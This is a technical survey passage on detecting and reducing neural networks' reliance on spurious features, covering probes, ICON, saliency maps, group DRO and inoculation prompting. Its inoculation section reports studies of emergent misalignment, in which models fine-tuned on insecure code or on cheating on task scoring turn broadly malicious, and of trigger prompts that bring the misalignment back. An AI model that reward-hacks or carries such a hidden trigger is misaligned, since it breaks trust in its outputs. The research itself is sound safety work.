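Probes and similar tools, which examine a model's representation directly, can give a false alarm if the examples used for the audit have correlations of their own. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier on images without any microscope lens in view, so it couldn't have learned to use the lens as a cue for melanoma. They then added a lens to many of the melanoma images in the audit set. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in this set increased from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts they tested, even though the classifier hadn't changed. A probe can get this result by detecting melanoma instead of the lens, because the two almost always occur together when the correlation is high.

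An audit set in which the cue and the label are unrelated would avoid this particular error. It is harder to build when there are dozens of correlated concepts, as in medical records. Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, considers all the concepts together:

1. Gather a few hundred examples with annotations for every concept of interest, and include the correct label as one of the concepts.
2. Find the combination of concepts and the direction in the representation that vary together most strongly. Remove them and repeat until a new pair adds very little.
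3. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the individual concepts, starting with the one that contributes most. Each later concept gets credit only for what it adds.
4. Report the rest as unexplained.

Suppose that age alone explains 40% of a layer's variance, employment status alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 45%. If age is the stronger contributor, it gets 40% and employment status gets the remaining 5%, with 55% unexplained, although a probe could score highly on both.

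In the skin-lesion experiment, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% importance in the last two layers of the classifier trained on images without a lens. The lens's relative importance rose from about 0% to 43% across classifiers trained on progressively more melanoma images with a lens.

Rane and colleagues also audited a network that identifies binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy (chance is 50%). ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This result supports ICON's explanation, although some of the drop may come from having fewer examples, because the balanced data was only part of the original set.

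For a network that estimates age from brain scans, a probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and almost none to employment status or sex. Independent statistical tests found no sign that the output depended on either feature after controlling for age.

When two concepts are closely correlated, ICON attributes the variance they share to the stronger contributor. This reduces false alarms, but it could hide a weaker concept that the model does rely on. ICON also assumes that the representation encodes concepts linearly, and it can only assess concepts that somebody has annotated. A large share of unexplained variance is a sign that something is missing, but doesn't identify what. Variance within a layer also isn't the same as influence on the output, as Lampinen and colleagues' network showed. This is less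 of a problem for ICON's results on the final output than for its results on earlier layers.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's answer. They seem well suited to finding unknown cues, because the tester only has to look at the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to rely on none of these. They compared saliency maps using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

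For hand X-rays with the tag, the reliant models' maps were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlights only the tag (0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method). The maps can therefore confirm reliance on a visible cue if the tester knows to include images that have it. But the clean models, which didn't use the tag, also produced maps that were moderately similar to the ideal map on the same images (0.46 to 0.61). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

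Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Some participants saw saliency maps. Others saw the training examples that had most influenced an answer, or scores for how strongly each human-chosen concept affected it. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Participants who had not been told about possible cues did not clearly reject the models that relied on a spurious cue, whichever type of explanation they saw. Their median rating was 3 out of 5 with each type and 4 in the control group. Among participants who knew about the possible cues, only those who saw concept scores rejected these models, with a median rating of 2.

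In the husky experiment, by contrast, highlighting seemed to help students notice the snow. But snow is easy to recognise, and the researchers had selected two mistakes that pointed to it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. However, Adebayo and colleagues' study gives reason to doubt that a person would notice the difference in the explanations and interpret it correctly.

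Sparse autoencoders can help test whether a model uses a feature found in its representation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a larger set of units, only a few of which are strongly active at a time, and then reconstructs the original. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one recognisable feature. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, set to zero the 1% of units whose activity correlated most with a known cue, then passed the reconstructed representation to the model's unchanged final layer.

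With only 25 labelled images per group, muting these units raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. On skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured bandage, it rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. The change in the network's answers shows that it had been using something in those units. It is less clear that the units represent only the cue, because accuracies on Waterbirds stayed about the same until the researchers had muted over 70% of the units. Ahsan and colleagues see this as a sign that the cue and the core feature are well separated. Muting random units for comparison would help confirm that.

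This method needs labels for the cue, so it can't discover a cue that hasn't been labeled. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues aim to identify a bias without such labels by decomposing the representation into concepts and applying gradient probes to the result.

Effective rank can be computed without labels, but a low value doesn't diagnose reliance, because it doesn't show whether a network has collapsed onto the bird or the background, and no natural threshold separates low values from normal ones. Park and colleagues could see that bias lowered the rank because they had a network trained on unbiased data for comparison, which a tester with only biased data wouldn't have. Deliberately restricting the rank has proved more useful than measuring it, as in their search for minority examples.

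### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group accuracies | Labels for the cue and enough minority examples | Minority examples may just be harder |
| Counterfactual edits | A known cue and a clean way to change it | Side effects of the edit; other versions of the cue |
| Partial-input training | A part of the input that shouldn't be enough | Cues that combine several parts; whether a full model uses the cue |
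| Another dataset | Comparable labelled data from a different source | The reason for a failure; cues that both datasets share |
| Just Train Twice | Training data and, in practice, some group labels | Memorised examples; a second cue; false alarms from rare classes |
| SPARE | Outputs from the first epochs | Weak cues; what the groups have in common |
| *UNMASK* | Text data, the trained model and two language models | Cues that code can't express; edits that change the label |
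| Probes | Labels for the cue | Whether the model uses the cue; false alarms from correlated concepts |
| Saliency maps | Images that contain the cue and an idea of what to look for | Diffuse cues such as blur; false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few labelled images with and without the cue | Cues without labels; units that mix several features |
| ICON | Annotations for many concepts | Missing concepts; nonlinear encoding; cues that share variance with a stronger concept |
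| Effective rank | Representations and an unbiased network for comparison | Which feature the remaining directions represent |

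## What reduces reliance on spurious features?

Several methods raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above 90%. Some give minority images more weight, while others replace the backgrounds or train the representation to ignore them. All need outside information about which feature matters. Methods that get this information from minority examples fail when the training data has none, but replacing the backgrounds still works because someone has already decided that the background shouldn't count.

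### Giving minority examples more weight

Standard training favours the background partly because the majority images outnumber the others. The simplest remedy is to sample every group equally often. This raises the effective minority share s to 50%, so the balance point log((1 − s) / s) falls from 2.94 to zero. The background alone then no longer helps lower the average loss.

Equal sampling ignores the fact that some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) takes this into account by minimising

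loss = largest of the groups' average losses.

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeatedly multiplies it by

e^(step size × current loss of the group),

then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose that one of four groups has a loss of 2 and the others have a loss of 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the difficult group's weight rises from 25% to 69% in 100 steps if the losses stay the same.

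Sagawa and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy under the three kinds of training:

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the improvement on the image datasets but did slightly worse than standard training on MultiNLI. The researchers suggest that equal sampling overemphasized the rarest group. Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group in all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

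These results depend on preventing the network from memorising the minority examples. If a network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest loss changes little. With default settings, group DRO reached only 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where standard training scored the same. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%.

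Small groups are also easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√(group size) to each group's loss, where C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice avoids this by using the images a model misclassifies early in training as a stand-in for the minority groups. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the smaller dataset used to refit the final layer.

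### Limiting the margin

Gradient starvation suggests a remedy that doesn't use groups: stop margins from growing so large that examples lose their influence on training. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues replace the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. For one example, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−margin)) + (penalty strength / 2) × margin².

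This loss is smallest at a finite margin, where the example's weight in the gradient, 1/(1 + e^margin), equals the penalty strength times the margin. With a strength of 0.1, that margin is about 1.63, and the example's weight is still 0.16. At a margin of 6, which training could easily reach without the penalty, the weight would be 0.002.

When an example reaches the best margin, the penalty exactly cancels its remaining gradient, so the example doesn't drive further learning. But the strongest feature alone would usually leave some examples above this margin and others below it. Those above push the model to rely less on the strong feature, while those below still contribute substantially to the gradient. Training can therefore reduce the loss further by using weaker features to even out the margins.

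An ordinary penalty on weights favours the strongest feature, because that feature gives a large margin with the smallest weights. In Pezeshki and colleagues' linearised network, a penalty on outputs instead makes the final response to each feature independent of every feature's strength. Strengthening one feature therefore can't weaken the response to another, an effect they call gradient starvation.

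One test of the output penalty used handwritten digits in two classes, low and high. The digit's shape predicted the training label 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. Its colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but 10% of the time in the test set. A network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test set, and one trained with the output penalty scored 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

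The penalised network had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits, leaving only the colour, both networks were right 9.4% of the time. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so the shape could outweigh it.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2% with a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs towards a chosen value. The researchers tuned that value and the penalty strength separately for each class. They also acknowledge that the digit benchmark allows tuning on the test environment, so its result shows what the penalty can do with good settings but not how to find them.

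### Taking larger steps

A higher learning rate can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports this in five architectures trained on coloured digits, MNIST-CIFAR and pairs of digits in which the brighter digit was the spurious feature. Accuracy on unbiased test data generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. A pretrained vision transformer showed a similar pattern on CelebA and Waterbirds.

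The researchers attribute this to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature, and large steps make its outputs grow quickly. The loss on misclassified minority examples then becomes very large, while the loss on majority examples nearly disappears. If minority examples make up 2.5% of the data and the network uses only the spurious feature, they account for about 10% of the total loss at a margin of 1 and 85% at a margin of 4.

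This fits the earlier account of the balance point, which is 3.66 at this minority share. Small steps would approach that point gradually, but a large step could overshoot it. At a margin of 6, the minority examples would push against the spurious feature about ten times as hard as the majority examples would push for it.

Across training runs, the peak share of the loss from minority examples correlated strongly with accuracy on unbiased data. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the researchers say their account of the mechanism is far from complete.

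Large steps and the penalty on outputs can both reduce reliance on spurious features, even though large steps make outputs larger and the penalty keeps them small. The penalty works by preserving the influence of examples that the network gets right, while large steps work by increasing the influence of those it gets wrong. Large steps can't work this way if the training data has no minority examples.

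### Replacing the background

If the data contains few or no exceptions, researchers can make some. In AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer do this for images:

1. Label a few hundred images by marking which squares of a coarse grid contain the object. For Waterbirds, they used 287 images and a 16 × 16 grid.
2. Train a small network on these labels to separate object from background, and apply it to the whole training set.
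3. Fill the hole in each background with a generative model.
4. Train the classifier on images that combine an object with a randomly chosen background.

AutoBackSwap breaks the correlation between bird type and background without anyone labelling the backgrounds as land or water. On Waterbirds without minority images, its worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points higher than that of the next-best method, which scored 79.1% even though it was given exact outlines of every bird.

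The quality of the filled-in background mattered little. Using the image's average colour instead of a generative model lowered the score by only about two points. Cutting out the bird too tightly did much more harm, probably because this removes parts of the bird and leaves others in the background.

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generate new scenes instead of reusing old ones. Pretrained models outline the bird, and an image generator creates four new backgrounds around it from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They then use contrastive learning, treating two versions of the same bird as a matching pair, before fine-tuning with group DRO.

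The full method, which combines generated images with a contrastive step, reached 92.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Without the contrastive step it reached 89.6%, less than the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO without generated images, so the generated images alone don't seem to have helped. The full method's 0.9-point advantage over group DRO is also smaller than the 1.3-point uncertainty in the group DRO result.

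### Removing the background from the representation

Zaazou and Thomas use the additive structure they found in CLIP and SigLIP 2 to train a representation that largely ignores the background:

1. Paste a cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and average the model's representations of the results. The bird's part is the same each time, while the differences between backgrounds average out. The result is the bird's anchor.
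2. Train a copy of the model to give that bird a representation close to its anchor on any background, by minimising 1 − the cosine of the angle between the two.
3. Freeze the new representation and fit a linear classifier to the biased data in the standard way.

In Waterbirds without minority images, worst-group accuracy rose from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2. The added composite images explain only part of this gain, since training on the same composites with ordinary class labels gave 71.4% for CLIP and 76.8% for SigLIP 2.

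The anchors' meaning also matters. With two arbitrary directions in their place, one for each class, the model still reached 90.2% on composite images but only 11.7% in a test on real photographs.

Zaazou and Thomas took their birds and backgrounds from the same collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds. This may have made the benchmark easier, so their tests on natural photographs are important. In two bird-classification tasks with a perfect spurious correlation, the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original representation. It also helped distinguish cars from trucks, even though the composites contained no trucks.

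The method only works if the spurious feature can be separated from the object in the image. It couldn't remove gender from a photograph of someone's hair, for example. It also makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds, which is a disadvantage if the same model is used to find pictures of beaches.

### Averaging over edited texts

A language model's user often can't retrain it, but can still change what it reads. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each test text to produce a version for every possible value of a known cue. They then average the model's answers:

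prediction = sum over cue values of weight × P(label | text edited to that value).

The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights on two tasks. The training data for each contained a strong spurious correlation, which the researchers reversed in the test data. In one task, the models graded solutions to maths problems, and the spurious cue was a closing sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, and the cue was gender. For example, 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals in the training data were men.

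The table gives average AUC in the same sense as for the chest X-rays, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Edited texts, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Edited texts, estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Original text, model trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Averaging did about as well as retraining on balanced data. It also helped models that the researchers hadn't fine-tuned. When most of the stated opinions were wrong, averaging with equal weights raised these models' AUC on maths from 0.113 to 0.609.

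Equal weights work well for ranking because, under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, the cue shifts every answer by a fixed amount:

log-odds of the model's answer = log-odds of the ideal answer + shift,

shift = log(share of label-1 texts with this cue value / share of label-0 texts with it).

Suppose that a cue appears in 95% of training texts with label 1 and in 5% of those with label 0. The model's log-odds for label 1 then shift by +2.94 when the cue is present and by −2.94 when it is absent. If the ideal probability of label 1 is 80%, the model outputs 98.7% with the cue and 17.4% without it, for an average of 58%. Averaging in this way ranks all texts correctly, but the averaged probabilities are too close to 50%.

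Recovering the ideal 80% requires weights of 77% and 23%, which are the probabilities that the cue is present or absent in the original training data, given the rest of the text. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This worked when the model had been fine-tuned to predict the whole text. When it had been fine-tuned to predict only the label, the estimated weights gave an AUC of 0.814 on occupations, compared with 0.945 for equal weights. The researchers therefore also provide checks for choosing between estimated and equal weights.

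### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

GRASP and spectral truncation try to remove an unwanted trait from the weight change that fine-tuning produces. Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune the model on the otherwise unchanged data, and then test it without the instruction.

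In a simple test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. Every training answer showed both habits, so the instruction supplied information that the answers didn't contain.

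Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This resembles a useful form of gradient starvation, since the prompt already accounts for the Spanish and leaves little signal to train the model to speak it in every context.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, examples of cheating on a task's scoring, or unusual tastes in art and music gave far fewer misaligned answers if "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had been added to their training prompts. They still learned the narrow behaviour in their dataset, such as writing insecure code. The meaning of the instruction matters, since a prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code did not reduce misalignment in this way.

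However, the trait can return under other prompts. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" could still trigger broad misalignment, although they hadn't used this prompt in training. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on data that would normally lead them to identify as Hitler. Models trained with one inoculation prompt never did so without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt.

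Later variants have reduced this problem but not removed it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a newly learned word in the inoculation prompt. Misalignment on one set of questions rose from 0.21 without a cue to 0.51 with the word "quarantine" in the prompt. Negating the original prompt often triggered the behaviour too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds several kinds of training prompt that don't ask for the trait. Leaving out the negated prompts increased average leakage across six experiments, which suggests that a model needs examples to learn when the instruction doesn't apply.

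Inoculation also requires a prompt that produces the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts intended to elicit bad advice often failed, possibly because the original model refused. It cites earlier evidence that prompts which elicit a trait more strongly also inoculate against it better.

### Why the training data isn't enough

Suppose that every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then give the same answer for every image, so they have the same loss. No method can tell from the data alone whether the task is to classify birds or habitats. Someone who wanted to sort photographs by habitat could have the same images and labels, and AutoBackSwap would destroy the feature that person needed.

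Removing the minority images from Waterbirds shows the effect. The first four rows come from Roder and Schweighofer, who used a ResNet-50, and the last comes from Zaazou and Thomas, who used CLIP.

| Method | Worst group, 5% minority share | Worst group, no minority images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
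| AutoBackSwap | Above 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Background-invariant representation | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining do even worse than standard training in the last column, because there are no minority images left for them to emphasise. Last-layer retraining worked better in a similar experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, but they had kept the minority images for the refit. The results of the last two methods hardly change, because these methods use outlines of the birds and assume that everything outside the outline is irrelevant.

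The penalty on outputs relies on a weaker assumption, that using more features is safer than using one. But if the background alone gives every image the best margin, using the bird as well cannot improve it. Even if the network learned both features, something would have to make it give the bird more weight when the two disagree.

A few training examples that break the spurious correlation don't fully solve the problem. In Pezeshki and colleagues' digit data, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so choosing shape required knowing that colour would become unreliable.

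Matton and colleagues show that a similar limit applies at test time. They prove that the right weights for averaging edited texts are the training-data probabilities described above, and conclude that the trained model and unlabelled test data aren't, in general, enough to identify them.

If the cue in the earlier example had instead appeared in 99% of texts with label 1 and about 21.5% of those with label 0, the model could still give the same answers to the two edits, 98.7% and 17.4%. But the ideal probability would be 94% instead of 80%, so the answers alone can't show which ideal probability is right. Estimating the weights from the model's text probabilities solves this problem only if those probabilities match the training data and the edits change nothing except the cue.

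The theory also requires every cue value to occur with every label. If a value never occurs with one of the labels, the shift is infinite, and the model's answers to the edited texts give no information about the rest of the text.

### Group labels in the validation data

Researchers can also bring in outside knowledge when they choose a method's settings. Many methods that don't need group labels for training still use them in validation, to decide how long to train or how strong a penalty should be. In Yadav and colleagues' main comparison of seven methods, all except standard training use group labels for validation.

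Tuning with group-labelled validation data makes the methods look easier to apply than they are. Sagawa and colleagues chose group DRO's settings using such data and reached 91.4% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training by average validation accuracy and reached only 82.2% with group DRO, even though they still used group labels in the loss. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Just Train Twice did worse than standard training when Liu and colleagues tuned it on average accuracy.

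Validation labels don't explain all of the benefit of these methods, since standard training reached only 63.7% when Sagawa and colleagues let it use the same labels. But even average accuracy is an unusually good guide for choosing settings on Waterbirds, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. A developer whose validation data has the same bias as the training data could choose the settings that rely most on the background.
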